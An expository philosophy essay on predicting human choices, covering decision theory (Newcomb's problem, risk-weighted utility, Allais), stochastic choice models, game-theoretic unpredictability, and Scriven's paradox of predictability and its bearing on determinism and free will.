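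But premises 1 and 2 don't entail premise 3, since distraction or weakness of will could keep Ann at her tea. Premise 3 follows only if we also assume that she follows the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), typical people do not conform to expected utility theory, and many philosophers defend it only as an account of how people should choose. On that reading, we can deduce only that Ann ought to leave.

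Even if we knew Ann was perfectly rational, we would still need to know which rule rational people follow, and decision theorists disagree about that.

### Newcomb's problem

The states in Ann's table don't depend on what she does, since drinking tea can't delay a train. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how reasoning can go wrong when the states do depend on what the person does. A student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that in both cases she will have more fun if she doesn't study, so she decides not to study. Her mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely.

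Everyone agrees that this is a mistake, but there are two accounts of why. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by how likely the agent thinks it is, given that she takes the option. Causal decision theory considers only what the option would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as making expected utility track an act's efficacy rather than its auspiciousness (what the act would be a good sign of). Studying raises the chance of passing and is also a good sign, so the two theories agree about the student.

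They disagree about a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already examined you and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Its predictions are right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Nothing you do now can change what is in the boxes.

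Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives formulas for any level of accuracy. If utility is proportional to money, the evidential values at 99% are

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. A causal decision theorist starts from her credence, *p*, that the million is already there. Since her choice can't affect this, she uses the same *p* for both options:

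one box: *p* × 1,000,000

two boxes: *p* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000 = *p* × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both.

Suppose that Maya and Tom face this choice. Both care only about money. They agree about how accurate the predictor is, and both believe that the boxes are already filled. Maya follows evidential decision theory and takes one box, while Tom follows causal decision theory and takes both. They act differently even though their desires, beliefs and situations are the same. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, represents this formally with one variable for the agent's model of the world and another for the decision theory that the agent follows, and neither determines the act without the other.

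Even if Maya believes that taking one box is rational and Tom doesn't, adding these beliefs to the description wouldn't complete the deduction. Davidson's diner shows that people can think one option best and calmly take another, so we would still need the premise that Maya acts on her belief. People can also follow a rule without having any opinion about it, just as they can speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar.

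More than fifty years of debate have produced no consensus on which theory is correct, so decision theory doesn't settle even what a rational person with these beliefs would do. Supporters of taking one box point out that people who do so almost always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000. Supporters of taking both reply that the one-boxers were lucky in what they were offered, and took $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted you to do well would advise you to take both, whatever she saw.

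Many philosophers have dismissed the problem as science fiction. Neal replies that the theories conflict whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, and that an ordinary person with good statistics could be that accurate. The predictor might sort people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and usually predict the more common choice in each category. The conflict also requires that you can't work out the prediction yourself. For example, a philosophy student who knows that nearly all her classmates take both boxes can infer that the opaque box is empty.

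Neal thinks it is rational to take both boxes in such realistic cases. But he argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate each person's thoughts, so you couldn't tell whether you were the real person or the simulation. Because the simulation's choice causes the prediction, causal decision theory would then also favour taking one box. So we can't predict Tom's choice from his decision theory alone, because it also depends on how he thinks the predictor works.

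The two theories can also disagree when there is no predictor. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose two people believe this. Each has a credence of 0.8 that he will get cancer if he smokes and 0.2 if he doesn't, purely because smoking would be a sign of the gene. Each assigns these utilities:

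| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | −10 | 0 |

The evidential value of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of not smoking is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. An evidential decision theorist therefore gives up smoking. A causal decision theorist keeps smoking, because smoking makes him better off by 1 whether or not he gets cancer. The difference disappears if they can already tell from their craving for a cigarette whether they have the gene. Lighting the cigarette then gives them no further evidence, so both smoke.

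### Attitudes to risk

People can also agree about causes and evidence but differ in how they treat risk. Suppose Ann can choose between a certain utility of 40 and a fair coin toss that gives her a utility of either 100 or 0. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so if she maximises expected utility, she tosses the coin.

Lara Buchak, whose objection to the rollback argument came up earlier, has proposed a different rule. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, calls it risk-weighted expected utility maximisation. We start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to get at least. We then add each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that improvement. With only two possible outcomes, where *p* is the probability of the better one, the value is

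U(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [U(better) − U(worse)]

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is expected utility. But someone who cares more about what happens if things go badly might have *r*(*p*) = *p*². For her, the coin toss is worth 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25, so she takes the sure 40.

In Buchak's example, a man chooses between a stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up that might fail or make him rich. The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01, so an expected utility maximiser narrowly prefers it. Its risk-weighted value is 3.10 if *r*(*p*) = *p*² and 4.88 if *r*(*p*) is the square root of *p*. Three men with the same credences and utilities could therefore disagree about whether to join and how close the decision is.

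These figures are utilities, not sums of money, so an expected utility maximiser may prefer £40 to an even chance of £100 if the first £40 would make more difference to her than the next £60. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to an even chance of two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but doesn't want to risk having no coffee. Expected utility theory can represent the second drinker's caution only by giving her the same utilities as the first drinker, as if she too had little use for another cup.

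Some combinations of choices don't fit any utilities at all. The French economist Maurice Allais described two choices in 1953. In the first, you can have a 10% chance of $5 million or an 11% chance of $1 million. In the second, you can have $1 million for certain, or an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people prefer the 10% chance of $5 million in the first choice and the certain million in the second. Let U(1) and U(5) be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and set the utility of nothing at 0. For an expected utility maximiser, the first preference requires

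0.10 × U(5) > 0.11 × U(1)

and the second requires

U(1) > 0.89 × U(1) + 0.10 × U(5)

Subtracting 0.89 × U(1) from both sides of the second line gives 0.11 × U(1) > 0.10 × U(5), which contradicts the first. Buchak's rule allows both preferences. For example, suppose *r*(*p*) = *p*², U(1) = 1 and U(5) = 2. In the first choice, the chance of five million is worth 0.02 and the chance of one million is worth about 0.012. In the second, the certain million is worth 1 and the gamble is worth about 0.99.

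Defenders of expected utility often reply that we have described the outcomes badly. Someone who gives up a guaranteed million and wins nothing also has to live with regret, so her outcome is worse than winning nothing in the first choice. If we include the regret, the contradiction disappears, and her attitude to risk becomes part of what she wants. This may be true of many people. But if we can add regret or a thrill whenever someone's choices don't fit the theory, any choices will fit it. Reid's opponents did the same when they supposed a hidden motive behind every act of obstinacy.

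Some people may not maximise anything. Herbert Simon suggested that people often take the first option that is good enough. Such a person's choice depends on the order in which she considers the options, even if her credences and utilities stay the same.

### When no option is best

Expected utility theory gives every outcome a single number, so it assumes that people can compare any two outcomes. This is doubtful, because someone choosing between a career in the army and a career as a priest may prefer neither and yet not be indifferent between them. We can test for indifference by slightly improving one option. If he still has no preference after a small rise in army pay, he was not indifferent, because the rise would then have made him prefer the army.

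Decision theorists can represent such a person with several utility functions at once, like a committee whose members disagree. Suppose some members rank three options A, B, C, while others rank them C, B, A. One proposed rule, called maximality, permits any option unless every member prefers the same alternative to it, so it permits all three. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, permits only options that at least one member would choose from the whole list, so it excludes B. Neither rule settles the choice between A and C. Even if we knew everything the man wanted and believed, and knew that he followed one of these rules, we could deduce only that he would choose one of the permitted options.

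Some philosophers think that in such cases the person always either prefers one option or is indifferent, even if nobody can discover which. If they are right, a complete description of his beliefs and desires would include this fact, and the deduction would fail only when he is indifferent. But this would not help an observer predict his choice.

Credences can be indefinite too. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You can bet on red or black, and you win $100 if a ball of your colour is drawn. The chance of red is 1/3, but the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Two people who have the same information and want the money equally badly may still bet differently. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest possible expected utility will choose red, while someone who goes by the highest will choose black.

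### Where the numbers come from

So far we have taken Ann's utilities as given. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive utilities from a person's preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. The preferences have to satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
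- **Continuity.** If B comes between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.

They proved a representation theorem: if someone's preferences satisfy these axioms, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For example, suppose Ann is indifferent between having her tea for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of catching the train and a 90% chance of getting neither. If we give catching the train a utility of 10 and getting neither a utility of 0, having her tea has a utility of 1. The choice of 10 and 0 is arbitrary, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit put different numbers on the same temperatures.

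In most decisions nobody supplies the probabilities, so Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives credences as well as utilities from a person's preferences. Savage considered acts that lead to different outcomes in different states of the world. For instance, breaking another egg into an omelette gives a large omelette if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. He used similar axioms but replaced independence with the sure-thing principle, under which a person's preference between two acts should depend only on the states where their outcomes differ. Preferences that satisfy all his axioms fix a single set of credences, and the utilities except for the choice of scale. Most people's answers to Allais's two choices violate both independence and the sure-thing principle.

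These theorems show that Ann's preferences match those of someone who calculates, but not that she calculates anything herself. They also start from preferences, so we still need a link between what Ann prefers and what she tries to do.

Revealed preference theory provides the link by identifying preferences with choices. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) traces the theory to Paul Samuelson, who tried in 1938 to remove unobservable utilities from economics. In the theory's strongest form, "Ann prefers the train to her tea" just means that she chooses the train when she could have either. Her preference then implies that choice, but only by definition. It also can't explain the choice, since that would amount to saying that she chose the train because she chose it.

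Choices also don't reveal preferences unless we know what the person believes. Beck repeats an example in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. If we concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful, we would probably mispredict what Sam does next time.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are real mental states, and that choices are evidence for them, as a trail in a cloud chamber is evidence for an electron. This view lets us explain choices by preferences and use what people say as further evidence of what they prefer. But if Ann's preference is a state distinct from her choice, we can again suppose without contradiction that she has the preference and doesn't act on it.

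### What past choices tell us about new ones

Defining preferences by choices doesn't by itself let us predict how someone will make a new kind of choice. If Ann has only ever chosen between the train and her tea, we can't infer anything about how she would choose between the train and a concert.

Economists assume that a person's choices are consistent with one another, and this constrains choices nobody has seen. If Ann has chosen the train over her tea, and her tea over her crossword, then by transitivity she will choose the train over the crossword, even if she has never had to choose between them. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of observed choices. Economists now routinely estimate utilities from observed choices and use them to predict choices from other sets of options.

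The predictions can be specific. If Ann is indifferent between her tea and a 10% chance of the train, the axioms imply that she will refuse to exchange the tea for a 5% chance but will exchange it for a 20% chance. She might not act this way, so the assumption of consistency is not true by definition, and people's choices in Allais's problems show that it is false of many of them.

Decision theory lets us predict Ann's choices between new combinations of outcomes that we have already seen her choose between, but not how she will respond to an outcome unlike any of them. Her tastes must also stay the same between the old choices and the new one. And we have to decide what counts as the same option, which her choices alone can't settle.

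Dietrich and List illustrate this last difficulty with an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who likes large apples is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium one. If there is no large apple, he takes the small one. No ranking of apples by size can explain both choices, because he picks medium over small only when there is a large one. His choices make sense if he is avoiding the largest apple in the bowl. He might be doing this to follow a rule of manners or to win his host's approval. Both explanations fit what he did at dinner, but which one is true may affect what he takes when his host is out of the room.

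The philosopher Johanna Thoma has used a similar point to defend revealed preference theory. A woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To describe her as consistent, we have to say that she prefers coffee on days without important meetings and tea on days with them. Thoma argues that people rarely form such detailed attitudes before they choose, so an economist's preferences are better understood as patterns in choices. Beck replies that this relies on too narrow a view of what mental states can be. Even if Thoma is right, we could not have used the woman's earlier choices of coffee to predict that she would choose tea. We would have needed to know about the meeting and her wish to stay calm.

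### Choosing with a probability

The rules so far return one option, or a set of options that the rule doesn't choose between. But people who face the same choice repeatedly don't always choose the same way. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule that returns probabilities. Each option has a positive value, *v*, and the probability that a person chooses it is its share of the total:

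P(*a*) = *v*(*a*) / [*v*(*a*) + *v*(*b*) + …]

As Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note, this is equivalent to the multinomial logit model, which economists use widely. In that model the values depend on utilities:

P(*a*) = e^(λU(*a*)) / [e^(λU(*a*)) + e^(λU(*b*)) + …]

Here e is about 2.718, and λ measures how sensitive the person's choices are to differences in utility. If two options have utilities of 2 and 1, the probability of choosing the better one is

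1 / (1 + e^(−λ))

The probability that Ann leaves is 0.73 when λ is 1 and 0.993 when λ is 5. When λ is 0, she is equally likely to choose either option, and as λ grows, she gets closer to always choosing the better one. Given Ann's utilities, options and sensitivity, the logit rule therefore entails the probability that she leaves, but it doesn't entail that she leaves.

Even this weaker premise can be false. Suppose Ann is equally likely to go to the station by bus or by taxi, and a second taxi firm opens that is just like the first. Luce's rule keeps the ratio of any two options' probabilities the same whatever else is available, so it gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3. But if Ann doesn't care which firm drives her, she should still take the bus half the time.

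Random utility models show where such probabilities might come from. In these models, each option's utility is the sum of a fixed part and a random part, and the person always chooses the option with the highest total. PrefGraph's *Stochastic Choice*, part of the documentation for software that analyses choices, gives the standard result that the probabilities are exactly those of the logit formula if the random parts follow the type I extreme value distribution, which is bell-like.

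The mathematics does not determine what the random part represents. In Access Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden explains that he derived the probabilities from differences in people's tastes. If the price of a train ticket rises, those who care least about going by train are the first to switch. On this interpretation, a probability of 0.73 means that 73% of people in a group take the train. Each of them might take it every time, with no randomness in their choices.

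Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020) attribute the randomness to the person making the choice. They derive a version of the formula both from axioms about behaviour and from a model of how the brain reaches a decision. In their version, the amount of noise depends on how long the person has to decide. If they are right, 0.73 describes Ann herself, not just our ignorance of her or the variety of people like her. But a noisy process in the brain could still be deterministic, like the rule that doubles a number and drops the whole part.

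The same probabilities can fit different accounts of what Ann wants. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) proves that a person's choices obey Luce's axiom exactly when the options she sometimes chooses are all optimal according to some preference, and a random procedure of a certain kind breaks the ties between them. The logit formula gives every option some probability, so we can always interpret its probabilities as random tie-breaking among equally ranked options. Ann may prefer the train and sometimes fail to choose it, or she may rank the train and the tea equally and break the tie in favour of the train 73% of the time.

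Reid said only that we can reason from motives to actions "with great probability". The logit formula gives this probability and shows how it changes with the strength of a preference. It also avoids his complaint that the "strongest" motive is merely whichever one prevails, because an option can have the higher utility and still not be chosen on a particular evening. However, strength and sensitivity are hard to separate, because utilities of 2 and 1 with a sensitivity of 5 give the same probabilities as utilities of 10 and 5 with a sensitivity of 1. So we can't tell from these choices alone whether Ann wants the train very much or is very consistent.

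An exact probability also doesn't have to be an objective chance. Suppose Ann has left on time on 80% of the evenings when she wanted the train and had tea to finish, so we estimate the probability that she leaves on time tonight at 0.8. We then find that she had slept well before three-quarters of those evenings. She left on time 98% of the time after a good night, but only 26% of the time after a bad one. The figure of 0.8 was accurate, but it partly measured how often she sleeps badly, which the model had left out. If every probability moved towards 0 or 1 as we added more facts about her, the original figure would have measured only what we had left out. If the probability after a good night stayed at 0.98 whatever we added, that could be because her choice is undetermined, as Reid believed, or because we hadn't thought to record some other fact about those evenings.

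## Agents that respond to predictions

The predictions considered so far failed because they lacked either a premise linking motives to actions or a fact such as how well Ann slept. Prediction can still fail even if people always take the option with the highest expected utility, so that this rule and their desires and beliefs together determine everything they do. It can fail when two people are trying to outguess each other, or when someone finds out what another person has predicted and wants to prove it wrong.

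### Outguessing an opponent

In the game of matching pennies, two players each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. One player wins if the pennies match, and the other wins if they differ. The game theorists Foster and Young used this game in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* to show that perfectly rational players may never learn to predict each other.

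If the prize is a dollar, the game has one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where each player does as well as possible given what the other does. In this equilibrium, both players choose heads with a probability of 1/2. Neither can foresee the other's next move, but each can correctly predict the probabilities, so they can be both rational and good at predicting.

Foster and Young then changed the prizes:

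| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| A plays heads | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| A plays tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

The players meet once a day. Their tastes stay the same, but neither knows how much the other likes each prize. For ten days B has alternated between tails and heads, ending on heads, so A predicts tails and plays tails to match. But if B is also good at predicting, B expects A to play tails and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong.

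The same thing happens whatever the players have done before. Suppose each player is certain to make a particular move and correctly predicts the other's. Then B would have switched if the moves matched, and A would have switched if they differed. So if both players predict well, at least one of them must be choosing at random, and the other must assign roughly the right probabilities to those choices.

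A rational player chooses at random only if both moves have exactly the same expected utility. If one is even slightly better, she plays it every time. Suppose the first ten days lead B to predict that A will play heads with a probability of 0.127. B is then indifferent only if

0.127 × U(buy cone) + 0.873 × U(eat chips) = 0.127 × U(drink coke) + 0.873 × U(buy shake)

where the left side is the expected utility of heads and the right side that of tails. For example, if B's utilities are −2 for buying the cone, 1 for the chips, 3 for the coke and −1 for buying the shake, B is indifferent only when the predicted probability is exactly 2/7, or about 0.286. At 0.28 B plays heads, and at 0.29 B plays tails.

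The probability that B's tastes happen to fit the prediction exactly is zero. Foster and Young assume that each player's utilities are drawn at random from a continuous range before the game starts. B's prediction can depend only on B's initial beliefs and the moves so far. Ten days of play can go in 4^10 ways, so B could have reached at most about a million predictions, and each would make B indifferent only for a set of tastes with probability zero. The same is true of A, and of every other day, so on any given day at least one of the players is predicting badly.

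The players in this example always act on their motives. An outsider who knew both players' utilities, and how each of them forms predictions, could work out every move in advance. The players can't, because they see only each other's moves.

### Foster and Young's theorem

The players in the example care only about the current day. Patient players are harder to analyse, because they might give up a prize today to influence later rounds, or settle into a pattern that both can foresee. Foster and Young proved that prediction fails for them too, under these assumptions:

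- Two players repeat a zero-sum game forever. In every equilibrium of this game, each player gives every available move some probability, as in matching pennies.
- Before play begins, chance alters each payoff by a small, independent amount. Both players know how likely the various alterations are, but each learns only his or her own payoffs.
- Both players are perfectly rational, and each gives later rounds less weight than earlier ones.
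- They may use any method of prediction that relies only on the moves they observe.

If the alterations are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict and play never settles close to an equilibrium. A player "learns to predict" if the average squared error in their predicted probabilities shrinks to zero, so a few bad predictions don't count as failure.

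The proof starts from the fact that either player can secure an average payoff of about zero by tossing a fair coin every round. Since one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, two good predictors must both expect about zero. But if either were nearly certain to play heads in some round, the other would foresee it and win that round. So both must choose at random for many rounds in a row, which requires them to be indifferent each time. For patient players, this indifference doesn't reduce to a simple equation like B's, but Foster and Young show that it still has probability zero.

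They also prove a weaker result for any game with a finite number of players and moves. If the alterations follow a normal distribution, there is some probability that a player never learns to predict. These alterations have no upper limit, so they occasionally turn any game into one that resembles matching pennies.

The theorem depends on strict maximisation. It does not cover someone who follows the logit rule, because she would choose at random even without an exact tie, when one move was slightly better.

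Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had published a more encouraging result in 1993. In their model, each player starts with beliefs about which strategies the opponent might follow over the whole repeated game, and revises them after seeing the opponent's moves. Suppose each player gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent is actually following, a condition they called a "grain of truth". They proved that both players will then, with probability 1, learn to predict each other's moves.

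John Nachbar objected that the condition is very hard to meet. Suppose each player in the ice cream game believes that the other plays heads with some fixed probability, but is unsure what it is. Each revises the estimate after every round and plays the best reply to it, which is almost always a definite move. So both play heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others. Neither is using a fixed probability, which is the only kind of strategy the other considered possible. Kalai and Lehrer's result is consistent with Foster and Young's because, in the games Foster and Young describe, at least one player's beliefs almost always lack the grain of truth.

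An outside observer may still find regularities that don't help the players. Suppose each player expects the opponent to play heads as often as the opponent has so far, and chooses the best reply. This method is called fictitious play, and in games like matching pennies its long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium. With the utilities given above for B, A would play heads in about two-sevenths of the rounds. An observer could predict this frequency very accurately even though no move was random and the players kept mispredicting each other. Hume was right that human conduct can be regular on average, but such averages may be of little use in predicting what a person will do next.

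### Games with several equilibria

Matching pennies for a dollar has only one equilibrium, so the players can work it out. Many games have several. Suppose Ann and her sister want to meet at the station but haven't agreed where, and can't contact each other. Each gets a utility of 1 if they both go to the café or both go to the ticket office, and 0 otherwise. They both know this and know that they are both rational, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

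It is rational for Ann to go wherever she thinks her sister is more likely to go, the café or the ticket office, and the same is true of her sister. Both going to the café is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the ticket office. Their payoffs and rationality don't determine which of these they should expect. If we also knew that Ann expects her sister to choose the café, we could deduce that a rational Ann will go there. But we would have to learn her expectation from other evidence, such as where they met last time.

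### Scriven's proof

A player in matching pennies avoids being predicted to win a prize. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Michael Scriven (1965) considered people who care more about proving a predictor wrong than about anything else that depends on their choice. He called them contrapredictives, and thought that people are often in this position in cards, business, love and war.

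More precisely, an agent is contrapredictive if the utility of surprising the predictor is greater than the difference in utility between the agent's best and worst options. When the train sometimes ran late, Ann's expected utility was 10 for leaving and 3 for finishing her tea. She is contrapredictive towards a neighbour who is trying to predict her choice if proving him wrong has a utility of more than 7 for her.

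Scriven supposed that a rational predictor has certain information and tries to infer the agent's choice from it. In Ann's case, his three conditions are:

1. Ann chooses rationally between at least two options, and would succeed in doing either if she decided to.
2. She is contrapredictive towards her neighbour.
3. She knows what information her neighbour has, and she can work out what it implies about her choice before she has to choose.

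Suppose the neighbour's information correctly implies that Ann will leave. By condition 3, Ann can work out that it implies this, so she knows what a rational neighbour will predict. By conditions 1 and 2, she then stays, which contradicts the assumption that the prediction was true. The same argument applies if the information implies that she will stay. Scriven concluded that the information must imply either a false prediction or none.

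The neighbour doesn't have to tell Ann anything for this to work. Psychologists already knew that announcing a prediction can make it false, and they could avoid this by keeping the prediction secret. Scriven thought his result was more serious, because "secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not".

Ann could also thwart her neighbour's predictions by tossing a coin, but he would then be right half the time. If she can reproduce his reasoning, she can make him wrong every time. Reversing his prediction at the last minute doesn't help him, because she can work out that he will reverse it. Predicting only how often she leaves doesn't help either. Scriven suggested that if the neighbour predicts she will leave on 70% of evenings, she can leave on 30%. Swapping the percentages this way makes no difference if he predicts 50%, but she can then leave every evening.

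The neighbour can succeed if he knows something that Ann doesn't know he knows. Suppose she thinks he has never heard of her wish to prove him wrong, and that everything else he knows implies that she will leave. She will stay to surprise him. But if he does know about her wish and her mistake, he can predict that she will stay.

### Who finishes calculating first

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's proof has a hidden premise, that Ann and the neighbour both have time to finish their calculations. If the neighbour runs out of time, his prediction is only a guess, and its failure doesn't matter. Ann also has to finish her calculation to be sure of falsifying his prediction.

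This is doubtful because the neighbour has to work out what Ann will do, and Ann has to work out what he will predict, so each needs the result of the other's calculation. For any given Ann, there could be a neighbour who calculates enough to predict her, and for any given neighbour, there could be an Ann who calculates enough to avoid him. It doesn't follow that both can calculate enough against each other. Similarly, for any number there is a larger one, but no two numbers are each larger than the other.

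If the neighbour finishes calculating and Ann doesn't, his prediction can be correct. If Ann could calculate for as long as she liked and choose only when she had finished, no one could correctly predict her choice. But Lewis and Richardson showed that, unless Scriven's hidden premise is true, an Ann with no time limit would sometimes have to calculate forever, which they did not accept as possible even in principle.

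They granted that for any predictor there could be an agent whom that predictor can't predict, but they denied that Scriven had described an agent whom no predictor could predict.

### A prediction that makes itself false

Stefan Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, gave a version of the argument that avoids this objection. The predictor has to write down 0 or 1 at a fixed time. Later, the agent chooses 0 or 1. Call the written prediction P and the action A. The predictor succeeds if

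P = A

Suppose that the agent sees the prediction before acting and always does the opposite, so that

A = not-P

The predictor then needs to satisfy

P = not-P

which is impossible. If it writes 0, the agent chooses 1, and if it writes 1, the agent chooses 0. This result is known as the paradox of predictability.

Instead of reproducing the predictor's calculation, the agent now only has to read the answer and do the opposite, which takes very little computing. Calculating faster doesn't help the predictor, because the agent still has time to react after the deadline. The predictor could succeed if it were allowed to wait until it was too late for the agent to change course, but Rummens and Cuypers point out that this would hardly be a prediction. Their version therefore provides a single action that no predictor, however powerful, can correctly announce. Lewis and Richardson denied that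 Scriven had found such an action, and their objection still applies to his claim about unrevealed predictions, because Rummens and Cuypers's version requires the predictor to reveal its answer.

An agent doesn't need a mind to be contrapredictive. A computer program can output 1 when it receives the prediction 0, and 0 when it receives the prediction 1. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Jenann Ismael (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. The red light flashes when someone enters the prediction "green", and the green light flashes when they enter "red". Anyone could build such a box, and ordinary deterministic physics would explain everything it does.

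### Predictors inside and outside the universe

If the box is deterministic, the state of the world beforehand and the laws of nature entail which light will flash. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish between external and embedded predictors to explain why someone who knew both the state and the laws might still fail to predict the light.

An external predictor is an imaginary observer outside the universe whose predictions don't affect anything inside it. An embedded predictor is part of the universe, as every person and computer is. When it writes down a prediction, that physical event can affect other things, including whatever it is predicting.

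Let U₀ be the state of a deterministic universe at some early time. The laws fix both what the embedded predictor will write and what the agent will do:

P = *g*(U₀)

A = *h*(U₀)

An external predictor's answer, P*, must satisfy a third equation, P* = A. This is always possible, because P* appears in neither of the other equations. Suppose the embedded predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution. Then P = 0 and A = 1, and the external predictor correctly answers 1.

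The embedded predictor has to satisfy P = A instead. The first two equations already fix both P and A, so this third equation may or may not hold. It never holds for the contrapredictive box, but it often holds in other cases. For example, an astronomer's calculations have almost no effect on Jupiter's orbit, so making the prediction doesn't prevent it from being correct.

The embedded predictor may know the right answer. If it knows that it will write 0, it can work out that the agent will choose 1. But it can't write 1 without changing what the agent does. *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens, 2022) illustrates this with a predictor that has the correct answer stored in its memory but can't reveal it. In such a case the paradox limits what the predictor can reveal, not what it can know. But a machine built to write down whatever it concludes can't reach the correct conclusion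 by the deadline, because it would then have to write it.

Some philosophers think that a machine could defy external predictors too. Takács reports in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that Victor Gijsbers argues that if a machine inside the universe could carry out the predictor's calculation, it could do the opposite of the result. Gijsbers connects this to Alan Turing's work on what computers can't decide. Rummens replies that many cases of the paradox, including the simple ones above, involve nothing undecidable, and that an external predictor could switch to another method without the machine being able to respond. Even if Gijsbers is right, the earlier state and the laws would still entail what the machine does, and only certain ways of calculating it would fail.

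### Determinism and free will

The paradox doesn't show that anything is undetermined. In the example, the laws of nature determine that the predictor writes 0 and the agent then chooses 1. Rummens and Cuypers think Scriven was wrong to infer from the predictor's failure that the information it used doesn't imply the agent's choice. Complete information about the earlier state of the world, together with the laws, does imply the choice. But the predictor can't carry out the deduction and reveal the result without making it false.

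Scriven himself thought that contrapredictive choices are compatible with determinism. He held that a contrapredictive person's choice has a cause we can discover afterwards, and that determinism implies only that choices can be explained in this way. If Ann stays at home to spite her neighbour, we can explain why she stayed even though the neighbour couldn't have correctly told her that she would.

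Takács disagrees, and argues that the paradox refutes "scientific determinism". But Takács defines this as the view that scientific methods could in principle calculate every event in advance, which includes predictability from within the universe. Determinism as defined earlier does not imply such predictability. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) takes a stronger opposing view, arguing that the paradox implies nothing about the nature of determinism or about whether deterministic systems are predictable.

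The paradox also does not show that people have free will. Scriven proposed an experiment in which a predictor announces a guess about whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and Scriven then does the opposite. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said, so the probability that none match in ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. Scriven would therefore almost certainly defy at least one prediction that an all-knowing predictor would have made. He called this ability to defy predictions "free will", but Ismael's box has it too.

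Unpredictability isn't necessary for freedom either. Rummens and Cuypers imagine someone who hears a prediction that he will help his neighbour mend a shed tomorrow. If he sees no good reason not to, he helps, and it would be odd to call him less free because the prediction was right. They suggest instead that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions they hear, because whether they act as predicted can depend on what else they learn. This control is compatible with determinism, but Rummens and Cuypers leave open how much of free will it explains.

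### Why no predictor can know enough

In the chapter *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) used the argument to show that deterministic laws don't stop people from adopting a policy of defying predictions. The later paper on counterpredictive devices takes up a remaining puzzle. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws and the position and motion of every particle, and could therefore calculate the whole future. If such an intelligence lived inside the universe, we could make it enter its prediction into the box with two lights. It seems that the intelligence must predict correctly and that the box must defy the prediction, but both can't happen.

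Ismael answers that nothing inside the universe could have the information that Laplace's intelligence needs. In Newton's physics, no list of past events, however long, is enough to determine the next one, because something not on the list could exert a force. We would also have to know that the list is complete, and collecting more events never establishes this.

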